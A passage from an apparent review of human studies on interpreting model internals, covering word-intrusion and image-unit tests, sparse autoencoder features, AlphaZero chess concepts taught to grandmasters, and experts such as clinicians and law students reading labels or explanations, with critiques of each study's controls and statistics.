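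Prouteau and colleagues also used a language model's embeddings to measure how close each intruder was in meaning to the topic's own words. Students did slightly worse when the intruder was closer (r = −0.145), which supports the suspicion about the correlated topic model in 2009. Correcting for this difference did not change the ranking of the methods in this study, but the effect is still a reason to match the difficulty of the questions before comparing two sets of topics.

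The other five students did a new task called topic word mixing, in which they decided whether eight words came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec came first in this task, although it had come last in word intrusion. Its topics seem to be easy to tell apart, even when readers cannot see exactly what the words in each topic have in common. Agreement between students was much lower than in word intrusion, at 0.27 compared with 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had no group of lay readers, so it does not show how much the students' training helped them.

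### Choosing between two images

In experiments on image networks, people predict what a model will do with a new input, which they don't do in word intrusion. These experiments use pictures in place of labels. To show what a unit responds to, a researcher can collect the photographs that activate it most. But a unit that detects feathers will mostly be active on photographs of birds, which also contain beaks, claws and sky. The alternative is a synthetic image called a feature visualization. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activity. The resulting image is meant to isolate what the unit responds to, but it isn't guaranteed to.

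Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to measure how well reference images help people predict the activity of units inside a network. Each trial tested one unit of Inception V1, an image classifier that researchers had studied extensively with synthetic images. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to choose the one that activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

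In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with natural photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50 percent. The photographs were meant as a simple baseline for the synthetic images, but people were more accurate and almost four seconds faster with them. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where 23 people chose correctly in 72 percent of trials with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph.

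The second experiment also compared experts with lay people and found no significant difference (p = .44). Borowski and colleagues suggest that later studies may therefore not need experts. But with 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experts' knowledge was also about models, since they were people familiar with this type of network or with synthetic images, while the photographs mostly showed everyday things that everyone knows enough about. The result therefore doesn't show whether a radiologist would do better than a lay person with units that respond to X-rays.

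Units that people found easy seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, but Borowski and colleagues write that participants' correct choices often surprised them. People can apparently match a new photograph to a set of examples without being able to say what the examples have in common. A correct choice in this task is therefore weaker evidence that someone knows what a unit responds to than a correct prediction from a written label would be.

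### Covering part of an image

People can also match whole photographs without knowing which part matters. Photographs of dogs would lead to the right choice whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this difference can matter. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. The patch lowered the unit's activity as much as possible in one copy and left it as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. This is a form of counterfactual simulation, applied to a unit instead of the model's output.

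The study had 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's first authors. Each worker took part in one of five conditions: synthetic reference images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or no reference images.

Workers were right 60 percent of the time without reference images and 66 to 68 percent of the time with any kind of reference image. Synthetic images had no significant advantage over the other kinds. They are supposed to show what causes a unit's activity, so this was the task where they should have helped most. The researchers who ran the study scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so a lack of effort or understanding among the workers can't explain the small gain.

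People scored 60 percent without reference images, which shows how much they can guess. A patch over the main object in a photograph usually affects a unit more than a patch over the background. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that someone who always chose the copy with the main object less covered would be right about 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hid the more uniform area, such as blue sky, gave the same result. Neither rule requires any knowledge of the unit, and people who saw reference images scored at most about five points higher than these rules would.

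One limit of the task is that a square of fixed size may cover only some of the relevant part, or several parts at once. People also did better when the two patches had very different effects on the unit, so some errors came from pairs with similar effects.

A later study shows how badly such a test can mislead without a control. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced MACO, a method for making synthetic images. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps the strength of each pattern at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only how the patterns line up. To test MACO, they used the task with covered patches in a pilot with 42 people. Participants who saw no synthetic images were right 83 percent of the time.

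The patch that was supposed to leave the unit's activity high had often landed on the background, so the other copy was obviously the wrong choice. The choice of units may have made this worse, because they came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot, and that object is often the most prominent thing in the photograph. If the pilot had included only people who saw MACO images, a score of 83 percent or more would have looked like a great success.

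Fel and colleagues then moved the second patch onto a different object or a different part of the same object. In the main study, which analyzed responses from 174 people and covered three networks, the older synthetic images gave no significant improvement over seeing nothing. MACO images gave a significant improvement, raising the odds of a correct answer to between 2.0 and 2.5 times those in the control group, depending on the version. Synthetic images can therefore help people in this task, at least for output units, but the effect became measurable only after the researchers removed the easy questions.

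### Less extreme images

In the largest of these experiments, people again chose between two whole photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

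With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet (Inception V1), the oldest network in the comparison. A score of 80 percent seems to suggest that people understand most units fairly well.

That score depends on very unusual photographs. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet training set by how strongly they activate it. They drew the reference images from the top 180 and used the next 20 as test images, then made a similar selection from the bottom of the ranking. Participants therefore had to distinguish a photograph at the very top of the ranking from one at the very bottom.

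The team then repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme test photographs and the same reference images. The medium version used photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity, the hard version the 95th, and the very hard version the 85th. Only about 13,000 of the 1.3 million photographs activate a unit more strongly than those at the 99th percentile, so the medium photographs are still strong examples. But accuracy already dropped sharply in the medium version. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to 50 percent, the level of guessing. With photographs as references, it fell further as the test photographs became less extreme.

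The harder test could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest levels of activity and to something else at moderate levels, because the reference images would then give people no information about the moderate range. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activity in 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong responses. This makes a sudden change in behavior less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one. In either case, someone who has seen only the strongest examples cannot predict what the unit does on most other images.

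Units that were easy to read in the original task did not necessarily stay easy in the harder versions, so the original task doesn't even reliably identify the units that people understand best. The labels in Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search engine may have a similar weakness, since they are based mainly on the strongest examples. A test of the "kidney stones" label would need passages on which the feature is only moderately active.

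### Ruling out the wrong image

Even the easy scores include some correct answers that do not come from understanding the unit. Participants see both the images that activate the unit most and those that activate it least. If the least activating images all show corn, for instance, a participant can reject a test photograph of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said that the weakly activating images played an important part in their decisions.

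In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for two of the networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the unit, and kept the weakly activating ones. For ResNet-50, people were still right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, they were right in 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials.

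In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the vision transformer, so ResNet-50 looked slightly easier to interpret. But the control score for ResNet-50 was more than six points higher, so the reference images added more for the vision transformer. A control also has to match the shortcut it is meant to detect. Borowski and colleagues included a condition with no reference images, in which people scored close to 50 percent. That condition could not detect the advantage of ruling out an image, because it removed the weak examples along with the strong ones.

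### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Most of these experiments tested individual units, but more recent studies test SAE features. One of them, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), asked 16 students with no special knowledge of interpretability whether SAE features and individual neurons were interpretable. The students gave ratings of "yes", "maybe" or "no" rather than making predictions.

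Colin and colleagues tested SAE features from six vision transformers with two tasks in which participants could not answer by ruling out a second image. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 crowd workers who passed the quality checks. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph.

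In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score compares the activity at that place with the activity in the rest of the photograph:

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is smaller than p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Here p is the share of the photograph with activity no higher than at the clicked place, and p_μ is the same share for a place of average activity. A click on a place of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest place scores 1. If a feature is active only in a small area, so that 80 percent of the photograph lies below the average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. This adjustment makes features active in one small spot comparable with features active over most of an image.

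In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model that compares images with text measured how well each description fitted the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Another model measured how similar participants' descriptions of the same feature were. The table shows the median scores, with the location scores multiplied by 100.

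| Model | Location | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller, labeled training images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labeled training images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

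The last four are foundation models, which serve as a general basis for many vision tasks. ViT-B, a model of similar size that learned from labeled images, did better than all four on location, fit and agreement. The foundation models' broader abilities do not seem to explain this, since Colin and colleagues found no correlation between a model's scores and its performance on other tasks. Features that were active in a small area tended to be easier to read. With only six models, though, all these correlations are uncertain.

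People's location scores were well above the chance level of 50, so they evidently learned something about where these features are active. But the task doesn't test whether they can tell if a feature is active at all, as activation prediction does, because it assumes that the feature is present somewhere in the photograph. Someone who mistook a feature for dogs' faces for one that responds to any face could click in the right place on every photograph of a dog, and would make a mistake only on a photograph of another animal.

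The fit score compares each description with the same nine photographs the participant used to write it, so it measures how well people summarize the strongest examples but not whether their summaries hold for other images. The scores are also close together, ranging from 0.253 to 0.274, while descriptions of unrelated features would score about 0.19.

Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest scores for location and agreement and the second-lowest for fit. They also named some features confidently but wrongly.

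## What have domain experts managed to read in a model's internal features?

Most participants in the topic and image experiments were crowd workers or students. Few studies have tested experts in the model's field, and their tasks were very different. Four chess grandmasters predicted a model's moves, five clinicians predicted when features would be active, and a physician and a trainee looked for the word that didn't belong. In other studies, experts only supplied or approved the names of features, which is weaker evidence because they made no predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

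### Extracting chess concepts

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program combines this with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts had formed in the network during training (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

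Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the activity of one layer of the network. To find one, they take a chess position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with a worse one from the same search. They then look for the simplest direction that separates the two:

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred continuation as along the worse one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero. As written, the condition also allows a v of all zeros, so a working version needs some minimum difference between the two continuations. For plans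 that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added worse continuations that branch off later in the game, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

This method produces an unnamed list of numbers. People can instead study example positions, which Schut and colleagues call prototypes. A position is a prototype of a concept if its own preferred and worse continuations satisfy the same inequalities.

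Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They had already limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. Next, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's prototypes. They trained this earlier version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

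The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then measured how well each set could reproduce the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The uᵢ are the basic directions, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that give the closest match. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Together, the last two filters left fewer than 2 percent of the candidates.

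A grandmaster may already know an idea that has a high novelty score. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, and the score compares only what appears in two collections of games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine ideas that chess players already know, though when and how AlphaZero applies them may be new.

### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

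The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they saw four puzzles per concept and looked for the best move without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. The third phase tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

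This is forward simulation of the model's output, with worked examples instead of a written explanation. The first phase is a no-explanation control. The third phase used new puzzles, so players could not succeed by remembering solutions. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the two tests so that neither would be systematically easier.

| Player | Correct before learning | Correct after learning | Change in percentage points |
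|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops the piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a Black pawn can chase it away, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward to h6, which weakens the protection of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players would normally consider a bad trade. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it isn't.

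In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and after seeing the solution called the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

No one told the players what any concept was, and they did not have to name it. They wrote down their thoughts at each stage, but their scores depended only on their moves. Schut and colleagues struggled to say what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, but warn that this may not capture it fully. That description would fit many good chess moves, so it would probably have helped the players much less than the examples did.

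Chess vocabulary may be a poor match for what AlphaZero has learned. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the center, could be detected with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from two late layers of AlphaZero. If AlphaZero follows the same pattern, a test that relied on written labels might have failed even if the players had been able to learn the concepts.

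Testing moves avoids this problem, but a correct move is only indirect evidence that a player has learned the concept. A grandmaster can find AlphaZero's move by calculating well, without learning anything from the examples. Schut and colleagues also point out that several concepts may contribute to one plan. A more direct test would show players new positions and ask which are examples of the concept, just as activation prediction asks people which new inputs activate a feature.

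The scores can also miss what players noticed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one.

### Could practice explain the players' gains?

All four players improved, but the improvement may not be specific to the concepts they studied. In the second phase, they saw many solutions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move. This could have taught them to distrust natural moves in general, which would help on new puzzles chosen in the same way. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that such a hint should affect players this strong less than weaker players, because strong players already look for unusual ideas. This is reasonable, but the first player solved none of 12 puzzles before the learning phase, so a general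 hint could still have helped.

Schut and colleagues ran a control for the student network that they did not run for the players. They trained copies of the network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the best continuations, and these copies improved much less than those trained on a concept's prototypes. The network therefore learned more from the prototypes than from ordinary practice. But training on one concept's prototypes also made the network better at random positions, so part of what it learned from them was general.

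Schut and colleagues could have included a similar control for the players with little extra work. Each player studied different concepts, so both tests could have included a few puzzles from another player's concepts. If a player had improved just as much on those, the gain would have come from practice or a change of attitude. A larger gain on the concepts the player had studied would have been much better evidence that the player had learned them.

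Chance could also explain the improvement. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least as lopsided as eight against two would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But that standard error looks too small. If scores change only by whole puzzles, these counts and this average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. The players who started lowest also tended to gain the most, as one would expect if some of the low first scores were bad luck.

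Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in difficult positions after studying a few examples. It is still unclear whether they improved by learning the 13 concepts.

### Clinicians predicting from written labels

The clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study had the opposite task. They read a written description of each feature and predicted the feature's activity rather than the search engine's output. The five clinicians work with Doctolib, the healthcare company whose research lab developed the engine's SAEs. They judged 30 features on 30 passages, and the feature was active on half of the passages. Each clinician rated every case independently on the four-point scale.

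Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five ratings for each passage and compared the averages with the features' actual activity. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The AUROC was 0.92. This is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher average rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counted as half. The 15 active and 15 inactive passages formed 225 pairs, of which the clinicians put about 207 in the right order. When the averages were treated as yes-or-no answers, 27 of the 30 were correct. In all three errors, the feature was active but the clinicians thought it was not.

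This is the most direct evidence so far that subject experts can use labels of internal features to predict activity. The clinicians were right on 27 of 30 predictions (95 percent confidence interval roughly 74 to 97 percent), while guessing would have given about 15 correct answers. In all three errors they failed to predict activity that occurred, which suggests that some labels were too narrow, but three errors are too few to be sure. The scores are for the average of five people's answers. Averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably have done somewhat worse.

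The selection of features limits the result more than the number of clinicians does. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, the top 2.5 percent of the 2,379 features in the automated test. In that test, MedGemma, a medical language model, read the same kind of description and predicted whether the feature would be active on each of up to six texts. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the correct answers.

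The gap between 0.81 and 0.44 therefore doesn't show that clinicians read labels better than a language model, because the features and calculations differed as well as the judges. If the interpretability scores came from the automated test, as seems likely, the top 60 features were selected for MedGemma's success on them, so it must have scored much higher than 0.44 there. MedGemma's figure is also an average of the correlations for each feature, while the clinicians' is a single correlation across passages for 30 different features. A fair comparison would need MedGemma's answers for the clinicians' 30 passages.

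The selection could also have worked against the clinicians. MedGemma is a small model, and it may have failed on some features because it lacked the medical knowledge to apply a good label. Experts would have had the most to add on those features, but the features would have had little chance of entering the sample. A random sample of all 2,379 features would show how often clinicians can apply a label that MedGemma could not, and how often the label is wrong.

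The choice of passages made the task easier too. The trials followed the format of the automated test, which counts a passage as active only if the feature is among the 20 strongest on it. Up to 64 features can be active on a passage, so this leaves out passages where the feature is only weakly active. When Bouchacourt and Brison included these in the automated test, MedGemma's average estimate fell steadily as the feature's rank fell. They take this as a sign that the labels can also be used to predict how strongly a feature will be active. But it means that MedGemma was more likely to miss weak activity, and the clinicians might have been too. The trials also used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, although features are rarely active in ordinary use.

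The automated test excluded the passages used to write a label and every other passage from the same articles. If the clinicians' passages followed this rule, nobody could have succeeded just because the label repeated the wording of the test passage's source.

It is less clear what in the descriptions helped. Bouchacourt and Brison also gave MedGemma a bare list of words that were unusually frequent in a feature's most active texts, and the list worked as well as the full description (average correlation 0.439 versus 0.440). Raw excerpts from the texts did worse, at 0.308. The clinicians saw only descriptions, so they too may have relied mainly on a few keywords. The descriptions were also less useful on other medical collections, where MedGemma's correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33.

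### Finding the odd word in clinical notes

An earlier study with medical experts shows how much difference a control can make. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) examined a model for medical coding, the task of assigning standard codes for diagnoses and treatments to clinical notes. Among other things, they wanted to explain why such a model sometimes treats a word like "and" as important evidence for a wound infection. Their explanation is that the model's representation of a word also carries information about its context. In one example, the features active on "and" included one they interpreted as a wound failing to heal.

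Wu and colleagues adapted the word-intrusion test to find out whether people could make sense of the features. For each feature, they took the four tokens (words or parts of words) that activated it most, with the surrounding text, and added a random token that did not belong. A licensed physician and a medical scientist in training, both collaborators on the project, tried to identify the added token. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

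The test covered two kinds of SAE and four simpler methods. Two of the simpler methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, are standard statistical ways to break data into parts. A third treated each number in the model's original representation as a feature. The fourth used random directions, which should have no particular role in the model. The experts judged 100 sets of tokens for most methods. A large medical language model did the same task on many more features.

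| Method | Experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained with the SPINE method | 56% | 44% |
| Standard SAE | 49% | 46% |
| Independent component analysis (40 sets for the experts) | 45% | 37% |
| Original numbers | 45% | 39% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |
| Principal component analysis | 41% | 29% |

Scores of 49 and 56 percent are well above guessing, but the experts also found the odd token for 44 percent of the random directions. Presumably the model already represents similar words in similar ways, so the tokens that lie furthest along almost any direction have something in common. Wu and colleagues note that some sets were easy because the same token appeared several times. An expert can find the odd token in such a set without understanding what the feature stands for.

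The SAEs' real advantage is therefore 5 to 12 points over random directions, not 29 to 36 points over guessing. With 100 sets per method, even the 12-point difference could arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The language model judged thousands of SAE features and did 5 to 7 points better on them than on random directions, which suggests a small real advantage. It is uncertain whether the advantage holds for medical experts.

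The physician and the trainee took a narrower test than the clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study, so even a high score would have shown less. They did not have to say what the four tokens had in common or predict whether the feature would be active on a new note, whereas the grandmasters and the clinicians had to apply what they had learned to new cases.

### Experts who supply or approve the names

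In medical imaging, experts more often help to establish what features mean than take a test on them. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) refers to a study in which pathologists interpreted SAE features of Virchow2, a model trained on tissue images, to audit and steer it. In such work, an expert determines what a feature means by reviewing it. The benchmark uses measurements of gene activity instead of a reviewer to check whether a model has a feature that tracks a particular cell type. This can show that a feature corresponds to something biological, but not that a pathologist could recognize it.

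An expert who reviews a feature's label usually sees it only beside the images that activate the feature most, and the label normally fits those images. For example, a pathologist could approve the label "inflammation" for a feature that responds only to one type of immune cell. The pathologist would discover the mistake only by predicting whether the feature is active on inflamed tissue without those cells and checking the prediction.

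Experts can also judge reports built from feature labels. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a model of chest X-rays. A language model described each feature using radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated it most. For a new X-ray, another step combined the descriptions of the active features into a report. A specialist radiologist then corrected 165 sentences from 30 reports by this system and two others. The SAE-based reports needed 7 percent fewer edits and had almost half the rate of errors with significant clinical impact.

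The reports would presumably have been poor if most of the descriptions had been wrong, so this is some evidence that most were right. But the radiologist judged finished sentences, and each report drew on several features. A bad description could go unnoticed among good ones, or the language model could leave it out because it did not fit the rest. A correction to a sentence also doesn't show whether the description was wrong or the feature was active on an X-ray where it should not have been. To tell these apart, the radiologist would have to see individual descriptions and predict which X-rays activate each feature.

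Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, come closer to a prediction test, although no pathologists read features in their study. Gleason grading rates prostate cancer by the shapes its glands form, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. Panels of three pathologists had outlined these shapes on 1,015 small tissue samples. Zafeiriou and colleagues further trained an SAE on 812 of the samples so that some of its features would match the outlines. This gave them names for 69 of its 2,048 features, such as "cribriform" for glands with sieve-like holes.

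Pathologists' outlines of cribriform glands can serve as predictions of where a feature named for those glands should be active, even though the pathologists never saw the features. On biopsies from a hospital not involved in the training, the combined activity of the 24 cribriform features distinguished tissue with cribriform glands from tissue without them with an AUROC of 0.849. For pattern 5, the most aggressive pattern, the AUROC on new samples ranged from 0.846 to 0.919, depending on which of up to six pathologists provided the reference labels.

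Zafeiriou and colleagues chose these names first and trained features to fit them, so agreement with pathologists was the goal of the training. In the search engine, by contrast, a language model wrote the label "kidney stones" only after the SAE had formed its features. The results on new tissue show that the match carries over to other samples, but not that experts could interpret the 1,979 features without names. The results also apply to groups of features rather than single features. The three shapes that make up pattern 5 have 15, 12 and 5 features, but only 20 different ones in total. Because many features belong to more than one group, a pathologist who predicted a single feature's activity from just one of its names could easily be wrong.

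Pathologists also disagree, particularly about cribriform glands and pattern 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues allowed for this by training the features to match the share of the three pathologists who had marked each piece of tissue, instead of a single verdict. In a prediction test, this disagreement would lower some experts' scores even if a feature's name were good, because two pathologists who read "cribriform" would expect the feature to be active in different places.

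## Does expertise make readings more accurate?

A pathologist who reads the name "cribriform" knows which glands to look for, but most other people do not, so only experts may be able to read some features. It is less clear whether experts read the other features more accurately than lay people do. The studies with grandmasters and clinicians had no lay readers, and the one comparison of experts with lay people on image units found no significant difference. Most of the evidence on how experts go wrong comes from studies in which explanations of a model's outputs misled clinicians, law students and data scientists.

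### The same knowledge can help or mislead

On a chest X-ray, a part of the lung filled with pus, blood or other fluid looks white. Radiologists call this consolidation, and pneumonia is only one of its causes. Suppose a feature responds to any consolidation, but its label is "pneumonia". The label is nearly right, and a lay reader would have no way to see that it is too narrow. A radiologist might notice that some of the strongest examples show fluid from heart failure, and suggest a better label. Such medical knowledge presumably helped the clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study.

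Now suppose that the feature responds to the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and in this example those patients have pneumonia more often than others. Most of the feature's strongest examples would then show pneumonia. A radiologist could explain the exceptions as early or mild cases and approve the label. Take 100 X-rays with these invented numbers:

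| | Portable machine (feature active) | Fixed machine (feature inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 40 |

A radiologist who recognizes every case of pneumonia, and expects the feature to be active on exactly those cases, predicts its activity correctly on 80 of the 100 X-rays. A trainee who believes the same label but misdiagnoses one X-ray in five, whichever machine took it, gets about 68 right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The radiologist scores higher because they diagnose better, but both are equally wrong about the feature. Only the 20 X-rays on which disease and machine don't go together could reveal the mistake, and the radiologist would get all 20 wrong.

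Expertise could also expose the mistake. Radiologists can often recognize a portable X-ray, and those who know that models pick up such shortcuts might check for this one. But medical training doesn't necessarily teach how models fail.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a similar situation with whole models (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with an AI model's rating, and about half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had relied on.

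The team deliberately biased some of the models. They trained one to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so it gave high ratings to patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age. Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

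Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. A model without deliberate bias raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps, but that difference could be due to chance.

Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the collarbones, so these participants were well qualified to see that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong area. Many may not have been looking for such an error, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of them did not know that models could be systematically biased. The experiment also asked them to diagnose patients, not to work out what the model had used. Some may have ignored the heatmap, and others may have noticed the highlighted bone and followed the rating anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians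 would misread such a heatmap if asked to interpret it.

Specialists may gain little from heatmaps even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing an AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps of the areas that influenced those predictions raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement.

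### Law students and the missing variables

Experts can overlook a warning sign, as the clinicians did, but an explanation can also omit it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The students most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most strongly rejected race and gender.

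Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. An algorithm generated three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that matched 97 to 99 percent of the model's outputs on new cases. Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

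| What students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The students' written reasons also showed that their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

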